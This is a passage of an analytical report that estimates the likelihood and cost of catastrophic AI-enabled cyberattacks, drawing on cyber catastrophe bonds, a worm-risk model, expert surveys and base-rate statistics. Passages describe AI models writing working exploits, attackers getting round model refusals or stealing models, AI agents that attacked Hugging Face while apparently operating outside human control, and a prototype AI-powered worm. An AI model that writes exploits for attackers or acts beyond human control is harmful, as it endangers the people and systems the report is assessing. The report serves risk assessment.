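| A | $1 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $600 million | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $500 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Someone who invests $100 in Class A receives $7 a year and, according to the model, loses an average of 82 cents. The remaining $6.18 compensates the investor for taking the risk and for the possibility that the model is wrong. The buyers probably expected to lose less than $7 a year on average, since a loss that large would leave them no compensation.

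This gives a rough upper limit on the probability. In the model, investors lose about 84% of their money on average when an event triggers the Class A notes, so an expected loss of 7% corresponds to about an 8% annual chance of a payout. The buyers therefore probably thought the chance was below 8%, possibly far below. Bridgewater's one-in-three forecast is much higher, though it concerns a different event and came almost a year later. The limit also applies only to the buyers, and anyone more worried about cyberattacks would have stayed away.

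The size of attack needed to trigger the notes depends on Beazley's share of the claims. If Beazley paid a tenth of all insured losses and insurers covered a tenth of the damage (both invented figures), its loss would reach $1 billion when total damage reached $100 billion. But the notes cover only what Beazley has to pay, so investors would lose nothing in a catastrophe that its policies exclude.

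Changes in the spread are also hard to interpret. Beazley's first two PoleStar Re bonds paid 13% and 13.25% for an expected loss of 1.26%, according to Artemis. By December 2025, the Class B notes paid only 9% for a slightly higher expected loss. The modelled risk had barely changed, so investors had probably become more comfortable with cyber bonds or had more money to invest. They still want extra compensation because cyber claims can take a long time to settle, which may lock up their money, and because a cyber catastrophe is more likely than a hurricane to hurt their other investments.

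The market is too small to represent investors in general. S&P counted only one new cyber bond in 2026 by mid-July, a $35 million issue that covers cloud failures, and cyber bonds made up 1.3% of all outstanding catastrophe bonds and similar investments. Beazley also benefits when investors consider a catastrophe unlikely, because it then pays less for protection. *Beazley partnered with Integral ILS on new cyber ILS fund platform* (Evans, 2026) reports that the insurer is also helping to set up a fund for cyber risk. Investors in the 2025 bond didn't have to rely on Beazley's own estimate, however, because Moody's RMS modelled the bond and, according to Reinsurance News, CyberCube provided a second opinion.

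Investors agreed the 2025 spreads before AI models became expert at writing exploits, so those spreads are a poor guide to the risk after Black October. On 23 November 2026, Beazley returned to the market to raise at least another $200 million, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026). If investors demand a much higher spread for the same modelled loss, that would suggest Black October had made them more worried, or at least less willing to trust the models.

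## How much would AI-built worms add to expected losses?

Halstead and Righetti estimate that AI-built worms would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected losses if AI let a quarter of professional hackers working alone develop elite exploits. They modelled worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. The estimate covers only the first major worm, because that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

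### Why the exploit is the hard part

Between 1998 and 2005, lone hackers often released worms. Tom Johansmeyer's list of cyber catastrophes includes 13 worms from those years, and lone hackers definitely or probably wrote eight of them. ILOVEYOU, released in 2000, infected about 50 million computers, and its author apparently wanted to prove his skill. The list's damage figures are unreliable, but other sources confirm that many of these worms spread widely. Only two of the 13 destroyed data, so the worms are weaker evidence that hackers would do that.

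Then defences improved. Email filters blocked worms' usual route. In 2004, Microsoft changed how Windows XP installed updates, and the share of users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90%. Apart from Stuxnet, the list contains no worms between 2008 and 2017.

In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The tools included exploits that gave full control of a computer without any action by the victim. One had worked on about 400 million machines before Microsoft released a patch that March. Two major worms followed within 11 weeks of the leak. North Korea released WannaCry after four weeks, and Russia released NotPetya in June. Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment because the exploits suddenly became free while attackers' motives and other skills stayed much the same.

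Development time and prices also suggest that the exploit is the bottleneck. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the main exploit, whereas a ready-made payload that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, a price that would fall sharply if tens of thousands of lone hackers could write one.

But the leak gave the exploits to everyone, and no lone hacker is known to have used them to do comparable damage. One unidentified developer released a worm containing seven of the leaked tools, but it had no destructive payload. Hackers had little time, because users were already installing the patch. Still, even North Korea's worm was full of errors, so the difficulty of building a worm around the exploits must also stop many people. Russia may already have had similar exploits and used the leaked ones to save its own. In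 that case, it could have attacked without the leak.

### Could the 2017 worms have cost $100 billion?

WannaCry contained a kill switch. Before encrypting files, it checked whether a certain web address was live, and stopped if it was. A researcher registered the address about seven hours into the attack, when the worm had infected some 230,000 computers. NotPetya's authors had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate what worse versions would have cost in several ways:

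| Method | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry spread for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Assumes that nothing slows the worm |
| Apply Ukraine's reported loss of 0.5% of GDP to the world | $408 billion | Depends on one minister's unverified claim |
| Replace 5% of the world's computers, the share NotPetya reportedly ruined in Ukraine | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
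| Use Lloyd's 2019 scenarios of a worm spread by email | $85–193 billion | Lloyd's explains only some of its calculations |

The third estimate contains an arithmetic error. Five per cent of 2 billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at the assumed $500 each would cost $50 billion.

The first method assumes that infections would have kept doubling every 1.2 hours. At that rate, they would have grown 50-fold in under seven more hours, raising the damage from $2 billion to $100 billion. But a worm slows as it runs out of vulnerable machines and defenders disconnect theirs. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to shut down.

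The security firm Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections, including repeat infections of the same machines. Fifteen million infections would have cost $130 billion at the roughly $8,700 per computer implied by the first method, or $42 billion at the $2,800 implied by Lloyd's mildest scenario. A worse WannaCry could easily have cost tens of billions of dollars, but the cost per computer is too uncertain to say whether the total would have reached $100 billion.

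A similar worm would spread less easily today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software checks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious code. Halstead and Righetti therefore use a rough range of $10 billion to $150 billion for losses from a future worm, though the range differs slightly in some of their calculations.

### Working through the model

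The model divides attackers into the five classes in the first section's table. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members can build a worm by the chance that at least one of them would release it. It then combines the classes:

*P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)*

Here *p₁* to *p₅* are the annual chances of an attack from each class, and *P* is the chance of at least one attack. The expected loss is *P* times the average damage. These are the authors' median values without further progress in AI:

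| Attackers | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Annual chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Individual professional hackers | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Criminal groups, terrorists and industrial spies | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Some leading cyber states | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |
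| All attackers | | | | 4.2% |

If nine in ten worms would cost between $10 billion and $150 billion, and losses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average worm would cost about $54 billion. The expected loss would be 4.2% of that, or $2.3 billion a year.

Suppose AI raises individual professional hackers' chance of developing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changes nothing else. Their chance of attacking becomes 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7%. The chance of an attack from any class of attacker rises to 5.8%, and the expected loss rises by $0.9 billion, to $3.2 billion.

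The increase is small because these hackers would still struggle with the rest of the work. But an AI that writes elite exploits would probably be good at the other programming too. If it removed that obstacle completely, their chance of attacking would be 21%, the overall chance would be 25%, and the expected loss would rise by about $11 billion. The two cases roughly span the published range of $1 billion to $10 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on how much AI helps with the rest of the worm.

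On the same assumptions, about one worm in eight would cost more than $100 billion. The annual probability of a worm that costly would be 0.5% without further progress in AI, 0.7% if AI helped only with exploits, and 3% if it also did the rest of the work.

The model has a structural problem, because it assumes that everyone in a class is equally skilled. It treats a 25% capability as a one-in-four chance that *all* the professional hackers can write elite exploits. If instead a quarter of them could, and skill and willingness were unrelated, the chance that at least one hacker was both willing and able would be 38%, not 21%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

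### What the survey found

The paper also includes a survey of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts took part in the first wave, in July and August 2025. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, also had 13 superforecasters but only four experts.

The main question was conditional on the hypothetical study described in the first section, in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits. Respondents were also to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The median answers for 2026 were:

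| | Experts: baseline | Experts: with AI uplift | Superforecasters: baseline | Superforecasters: with AI uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled in both groups. But Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage figures implausible, because they are about ten times the average annual loss from such worms between 2009 and 2025, which was on the order of $1 billion.

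The extreme tail may be part of the explanation. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026. Even at $3 trillion, that chance would add $3 billion to the expected loss, nearly a third of the superforecasters' baseline. Yet the authors' upper limit for a single worm is $150 billion.

The proportional increases may be more reliable than the dollar amounts. If AI multiplied the historical loss of $1 billion a year by three to five, it would add $2 billion to $4 billion a year, which is within the model's range.

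Estimates of the baseline expected loss from the first $10 billion worm are very uncertain. The experts' answers imply a loss of $2.4 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $470 million to $12 billion. The superforecasters' answers imply $990 million a year, with an interval from $110 million to $7.8 billion, about a 70-fold range.

### Would states and criminals release a worm?

The authors, the median expert and the median superforecaster all thought it very likely that at least one lone hacker would release a destructive worm if able to, although individual respondents' answers varied widely. The medians were much further apart for organised groups and states:

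| Chance that at least one would be willing in a given year | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, terrorists and industrial spies | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Some leading cyber states | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The low figure for criminals has some support. In 2008, a Ukrainian group built Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers, but never used it for a major attack because the worm had attracted too much attention. Terrorists might care less about being caught, but none is known to have launched a major worm.

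North Korea is the most worrying state because it has already released a worm, WannaCry. But victims paid only about $250,000 to WannaCry's ransom addresses, while North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and have since stolen far more from cryptocurrency exchanges. A government that wants money has little reason to use worms again, although a government at war might want to cause destruction. Russia has not released a destructive worm since NotPetya, which also hurt Russian companies.

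Respondents also disagreed about how skilled the middle classes of attackers are. Some experts thought states such as North Korea and Iran had a 1 to 5% chance of being able to develop elite exploits, while several others put it above 50%. These states matter a great deal in the baseline but less if AI gives thousands of individuals the same ability.

When put into the model, the survey medians imply much higher risks than the respondents estimated directly. The experts' medians imply a 38% annual chance of a major worm without further progress in AI, compared with their direct estimate of about 12%. The superforecasters' medians imply 26%, compared with about 5%. Some of the gap arises because the direct question covered only worms that cost at least $10 billion, and multiplying medians can also produce a result that no respondent believes. But a 38% annual chance implies six or seven major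 worms between 2009 and 2025, and there were only two. The experts probably overestimated how willing states are to attack.

### Would safeguards or a head start help?

The survey compared unrestricted release with two alternatives. In one, companies keep the model on their own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits and try to stop users from bypassing the refusals. In the other, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else.

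The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed about how much. They expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled hackers. More skilled attackers could get around the refusals, or steal the model and sell exploits to others. Lone hackers could then buy exploits they couldn't make themselves, which would weaken the safeguards against them too.

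Several respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be enough. Halstead and Righetti think users install 90% of patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months. That would leave defenders about a month to find a flaw and write the patch if slower users are to install it before the public release. Checking new software with AI before selling it would take longer to help, perhaps six to 12 months, as customers replace old versions. A head start would probably help most with the flaws that are easiest to find, which less skilled attackers would also be most likely to find.

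### What has changed since the survey?

The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both forecasts now look conservative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, did so 181 times. Mythos also wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws.

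The authors still didn't think AI had reached the threshold. None of the exploits Anthropic described satisfied every part of their definition. One required no action by the victim and gave the attacker full control, but the software it attacked had too few users. These results also came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, whereas the threshold concerns moderately skilled people working alone. And Mythos was available only to vetted organisations.

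Access may not stay so limited. The paper calls it hard to rule out that an open model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would reach the threshold. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap held, open models would have matched April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though they may not have improved as suddenly as it did. OpenAI's Astra has since surpassed Mythos Preview in hacking tests.

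The survey's condition therefore looks much closer to being met than it did in 2025, but attacks have not yet followed the path in the model. The most expensive incident of Black October was a theft, and British officials found that AI-assisted attackers were using known weaknesses. Either attackers don't have elite exploits, or those who do have found better uses for them than a destructive worm.

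### What the model leaves out

The estimate assumes that AI gives defenders no extra help. Patches developed with AI could leave fewer computers vulnerable, and backups reduce the damage to the rest. But a worm whose exploit gives it high privileges may be able to destroy any backups that are connected. NotPetya nearly wiped all of Maersk's data, but one crucial backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

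Other omissions make the total too low. The model excludes deaths, espionage, attacks on physical equipment, and any worms that follow the first. It also excludes worms that combine several weaker exploits or change their own code as they spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a prototype AI-powered worm. Scientific American reports that the prototype can learn and doesn't rely on a single weakness, and that its creators kept it in an isolated virtual environment.

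Such a worm might not need an elite exploit, so a test for elite exploits could miss the danger, and patching one flaw wouldn't stop it. But it would probably spread more slowly than WannaCry if it had to consult an AI model at every step, which would give defenders more time to notice it. Nobody knows how far one would get on real networks, so it is hard to estimate how much these worms would add to the $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected losses.

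## What probabilities do experts, forecasters and investors give?

The most relevant expert surveys imply an annual probability of about 4 to 5%, but the events they cover include much more than cyberattacks. The hedge fund Bridgewater assumes a one-in-three chance that an event it hasn't defined will happen within a year. None of these figures is for a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack alone, which a survey respondent with consistent views would consider less likely than the broader events in the surveys.

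### An AI disaster of any kind

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public said 35%.

The two causes that forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure without any attacker. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The institute ranked these causes but didn't divide the 62% among them. If cyberattacks made up a third of the total, and a quarter of those attacks did $100 billion in damage while the rest only reached 50 deaths, the probability of a $100 billion cyberattack by 2050 would be about 5%. Both fractions are invented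 for illustration.

The panel thought a major AI disaster was more likely than not by 2050, but its forecasts for ordinary cybercrime were less dramatic. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert expects annual losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031. If AI progresses rapidly, the median forecast is $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. A rise to $70 billion would mean growth of about 22% a year, slower than the growth of about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025.

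### Weapons and cyberattacks together

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks between September and November 2025 (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 21% to catastrophic harm from "weapons & cyberattacks" over five years if governments and organisations carried on as before, and 12% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Because the category includes weapons, the 21% is not the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack alone.

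The category also covers biological and other weapons, and harm could be catastrophic in any of ten areas, including privacy. An expert who feared an engineered pandemic but considered cyberattacks a minor threat could therefore have given a high estimate.

The question also seems to cover total harm over five years, not harm from one event. Five years of cyber-enabled crime at the 2025 level would cost more than $100 billion even without a catastrophe, although much of that crime is fraud, which the survey treats as a separate risk.

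The 21% is a mean, so a minority of very worried experts could have raised it. For example, the mean would be 21% if eight in ten experts had answered 5% and the other two 85%. Saeri and colleagues don't report that pattern, but they say experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

Combining the survey's risks as if they were independent would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap and the researchers warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, which corresponds to about 2% a year. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%.

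### AI outside human control

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most had worked for the US government. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. One in four gave at least a 10% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050.

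Neither of those questions is specifically about cyberattacks, and AI could operate outside human control without doing much harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July arguably operated that way for several days.

Forty-two people, mostly cybersecurity specialists, answered an optional section on cybersecurity. Of these, 57% expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers, and 90% rated AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws a high or critical risk. But 88% expected AI to significantly improve or transform cyber defence. These answers show the direction of change respondents expect, but they can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

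### A crowd forecast with a known result

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which opened on 19 December 2025, 67 people forecast whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The crowd's final probability was 4%, although a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough to qualify. No qualifying attack happened.

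That was the last reading before the question closed, when almost no time was left for an attack. Treating it as a forecast for the whole six months would give a meaningless annual probability of about 7%.

The result is also a poor measure of how many serious attacks there were, because an attack had to meet several conditions at once. Only attacks on 19 named countries counted, and Poland wasn't one of them, so the December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites couldn't have qualified. The attack on French supermarket refrigerators would probably have met the conditions on disruption and state involvement if it had happened before the deadline, but there is no public evidence that the attackers used AI.

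### Bridgewater and the AI industry

In their note of 13 November 2026, Attar and Habib estimated a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" in the coming year and said Bridgewater was investing on that basis. They did not say how much damage would count as destabilizing, and promised to discuss the impacts in a later note. A week without card payments would surely count, but a hack that made share prices fall sharply might too.

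Attar and Habib argue that attackers are only starting to learn how to use AI and have more room to improve than defenders. Defenders had a head start before capable open models appeared in the summer of 2026, but Attar and Habib doubt defenders will get another. They think open models will soon be able to run whole attacks without a human. These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but they don't explain why the chance of a destabilising one should be a third rather than, say, a tenth.

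Bridgewater has money at stake, which makes its forecast more serious than a casual remark. MarketWatch's *Here's the precise moment when cyberattacks started increasing exponentially* (2026) puts the firm's assets at $102.4 billion at the end of 2025. Bridgewater loses money if it pays for protection against an attack that never comes, but it could profit if other investors came to share its fears and bought assets it already held.

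The one-in-three figure may also be higher than the firm's best guess. Attar and Habib say that by the time damaging attacks on key infrastructure are obvious, it will be too late for investors to react. An investor who believed the chance was 15% might plan as if it were 33% if being unprepared would cost much more than being too cautious.

The AI industry insiders who spoke to Curi in October sounded more certain, since many believed a major event would happen within six to 12 months. They didn't state a probability, but if they meant that an event was more likely than not, that implies a chance of over 50% within a year. It isn't clear how many of their colleagues disagreed.

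The leaders interviewed by VandeHei and Allen gave no probability either. The best case they described was regular outages and small scares, such as losing access to a bank or air travel for a day. The columnists said they were writing "neither to forecast nor frighten".

### Converting the figures to annual probabilities

If the annual probability *p* stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance *P* that it happens at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which can be rearranged to give:

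*p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)*

For the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, *P* is 62% and *n* is 24.5 years, from mid-2026 to the end of 2050. The annual risk is therefore 1 − 0.38^(1/24.5), or 3.9%. A risk of 2.5% every year, which is 62% divided by 24.5, would produce only a 47% chance by the end of 2050.

| Source | Event | Probability | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% in 24.5 years | 3.9% |
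| The same survey, superforecasters | Same | 70% in 24.5 years | 4.8% |
| The same survey, public | Same | 35% in 24.5 years | 1.7% |
| Saeri and colleagues, no new precautions | Catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | 21% in 5 years | 4.6% |
| The same survey, with precautions | Same | 12% in 5 years | 2.5% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | 33% in 10 years | 3.9% |
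| Attar and Habib | Economically destabilising attack | 33% in 1 year | 33% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | State-linked, AI-enabled disruption in a G20 country | 4% at closing | Can't be converted |
| Industry insiders quoted by Curi | "Major event" | Unstated, within 6 to 12 months | Can't be converted |

Several of the annual figures are close to 4%, but this is partly a coincidence. The sources describe different events, so their figures don't confirm one another.

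### Is the risk the same every year?

The conversion assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful when the technology is changing quickly. AI models became much better at hacking over a few months in 2026, and open models may soon give anyone the same abilities. The risk could later fall if developers fix flaws faster than attackers find new ones.

Assuming a constant annual risk can also hide a forecaster's uncertainty about how high that risk is. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. Their probability for the whole period to 2050 would be 61%, almost the same as the experts' answer. But their probability for the first year would be 10.5%, because they give even odds to the 20% risk, under which the disaster would probably come early.

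The Forecasting Research Institute's panel doesn't seem to think this way. The experts gave a 25% chance that a major AI-driven event, if one happens, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2035. On the same condition, the forecaster in the example would give a 63% chance that it happens before the end of 2031.

Multiplying those percentages by 62% gives the chance of an event by each date. The annual risk in each period follows from the same formula as before:

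| Period | Chance of an event by the end | Annual risk during the period |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 31% | 4.9% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 62% | 3.9% |

This is approximate because it combines the medians of two different questions. Still, the experts' answers imply a risk that stays close to 4% and rises somewhat in the early 2030s, so the constant rate is a fair summary of their views.

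They answered before Astra's release and Black October, so they may no longer believe it. They could accept Bridgewater's one-in-three chance for the coming year and keep their 62% only if they expected the annual risk to fall to about 2.4% after that.

### Why the answers differ so much

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the expert panel gave much lower probabilities when the threshold for harm was higher. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, the median by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. That is 0.04% to 0.2% a year, roughly 20 to 100 times lower than the annual probability of the smaller event.

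Small choices about thresholds can also affect estimates. Saeri and colleagues originally planned to call a loss of more than $10 billion "catastrophic", but raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap in the scale, so experts who expected a loss of, say, $50 billion had to choose between "severe", which was too low, and "catastrophic", which was too high.

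Even careful researchers can misreport what a question measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented early results from its panel, originally treated one question as asking how likely something was. The question had asked respondents to predict what other people would later conclude. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the error.

The choice of respondents also matters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, so many of them may know little about power grids or malware. The MIT and Queensland survey let people nominate themselves and rate the risks they considered their specialty, which could attract those who worry most. Superforecasters gave a higher number than experts on the question about 50 deaths or $100 billion and a lower one in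 GovAI's survey about worms, so expert exaggeration alone would not explain the differences.

The incentive to be accurate is weak in most of these cases. Nobody can score a 2050 forecast for another 24 years, and an anonymous survey respondent loses nothing by being wrong. Bridgewater will find out sooner whether it was right, but it set no threshold for "destabilising", so it could argue afterwards about whether an attack qualified.

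### How accurate have forecasters been about AI?

The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

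Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, superforecasters more so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, language models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Respondents in GovAI's survey may have made the same mistake about hacking, since they expected AI to write elite exploits later than now seems likely.

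Forecasters haven't always erred in that direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Open Philanthropy's own analysis covers 69 questions with clear answers, but mostly uses the crowd's forecast when each question closed. Like RAND's 4%, such a forecast can look accurate because most of the uncertainty has gone by then.

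Forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating the harm, because a catastrophe also requires someone willing to attack and a victim who can't recover quickly. They could easily overestimate how willing attackers are and how long victims take to recover. In GovAI's survey, the experts' answers about attackers' willingness implied far more major worms than there have been. A forecaster might therefore expect capable AI too late but overestimate the chance of disaster once it arrives, and these errors would partly cancel out.

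Past accuracy is an especially poor guide to forecasts of rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters, when the true chance of each is 4%. There is a 9% chance that no more than one happens, and the forecasts would then look fine despite being four times too low. Nobody has a record of 100 resolved questions about cyber catastrophes, so readers can't tell from forecasters' results whether an annual probability of 1% or 4% is closer to the truth.

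## How much should decades without a catastrophe lower the estimate?

After 35 years without a catastrophic cyberattack, an annual probability of 10% or more is very hard to believe, but a probability of 1% is almost as believable as it was at the start. If AI has changed what attackers can do, those years are weaker evidence about the future, and how much weaker depends on why no catastrophe happened.

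### What 35 quiet years can rule out

The phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" dates from 1991, so a natural starting point is 35 years with no events. Statisticians have several ways to turn a count of zero into an annual probability:

| Method | Calculation | Annual probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | (0 + 1) / (35 + 2) | 2.7% | An estimate that treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible at the start |
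| Jeffreys prior | (0 + ½) / (35 + 1) | 1.4% | An estimate that gives more weight at the start to probabilities near 0 and 100% |
| Rule of three | 3 / 35 | At most 8.6% | An upper limit: a higher risk would have had less than a 5% chance of producing 35 quiet years |

Laplace's rule in effect adds one imaginary event and one imaginary quiet year to the record, while the Jeffreys prior adds half of each. With no real events to count, the imaginary ones determine the answer, so the Jeffreys estimate is about half of Laplace's. The rule of three avoids this problem but gives only an upper limit. Medical researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding none doesn't prove the drug is safe.

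If the annual risk of a catastrophe had been 10%, the chance of 35 years without one would have been 2.5%. At 1% it would have been 70%, and at 0.1% it would have been 97%. The record is therefore strong evidence for 1% over 10%, because it is 28 times as likely at the lower risk. It is almost no evidence for 0.1% over 1%, because it is only 1.4 times as likely.

Laplace's rule also has a questionable starting point, because it implies a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the very first year. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* argues that this usually makes the rule overestimate the risk of unprecedented events, and proposes starting from a more sensible first-year probability. The table applies that correction to cyberattacks:

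| Probability someone would have given for the first year | Annual probability after 35 quiet years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 18.5-fold |
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.5-fold |
| 2% | 1.2% | 1.7-fold |
| 0.5% | 0.43% | 1.2-fold |

Decades without a catastrophe should completely change the mind of someone who expected one almost immediately, but should barely change the estimate of someone who thought the risk was one in 200. Choosing the starting probability takes judgement. Open Philanthropy used a similar method to estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2036, and its central answer was about 8%, but other choices its researcher found plausible gave answers from 1% to 18%.

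Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the original rule also gives different answers depending on whether time is counted in years or decades. In their corrected version, after *T* years without an event, the chance of none in the next *t* years is 1 / (1 + *t*/*T*). For cyberattacks, this gives a 22% chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years.

The start date is harder to settle. Few essential services depended on the internet in 1991, so perhaps many of the early quiet years should not count. Starting in 2000 raises Laplace's estimate to 3.6%, and starting in 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, raises it to 9%. These estimates are higher only because they use fewer years of evidence, which leaves them closer to the arbitrary 50% that the rule starts with.

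### From $10 billion to $100 billion

Smaller events can provide some of the evidence that the missing catastrophes can't. Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which making an event ten times larger always divides its frequency by the same number. For losses, the formula is:

*P(loss of at least x) = P(loss of at least y) × (x / y)^(−a)*

The exponent *a* determines how quickly large events become rare. To use the formula, suppose that a cyber event costing at least $10 billion has a 5% annual probability. That is close to what Laplace's rule gives for one such event, NotPetya, in 35 years (2/37, or 5.4%). The probability of a $100 billion event is then:

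| Exponent | A tenfold larger event is rarer by a factor of | Annual probability of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 0.16% |

All three estimates are below the 2.7% given by Laplace's rule. They are also compatible with the record, since even a 1% annual risk leaves a 70% chance of 35 years without a catastrophe.

The 5% is debatable. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) extends his list of cyber catastrophes to 24 and adjusts their costs for inflation. Ten of them cost at least $10 billion in 2025 dollars, and the largest, SoBig, cost $73 billion. Ten in 28 years is about 0.36 a year. With an exponent of 0.7, that rate implies a 7% chance each year of an event costing at least $100 billion. But nine of the ten happened before 2009, and their cost estimates are probably far too high.

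### Which exponent fits cyber losses?

The exponent of 0.7, with a margin of error of 0.1, comes from *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008), where data breaches are measured by the number of personal identities lost. The exponent for dollar losses may differ, because large breaches usually cost less per record. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) cites a study of moderate-sized breaches in which ten times as many records cost only about 5.8 times as much. If that held at every size, an exponent of 0.7 for records would become about 0.92 for dollars, and the $100 billion event would have a probability of 0.6%.

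Researchers have also disagreed about whether very large breaches make up a growing share of all breaches. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) reported that they do, with the exponent falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Other researchers found no such trend. The 2015 study also estimated the maximum possible breach at about 200 million records and projected that this ceiling would rise by half within five years. Yahoo later disclosed that a 2013 breach had affected all three billion of its accounts. A ceiling estimated from past events can be far too low if the largest event hasn't been disclosed.

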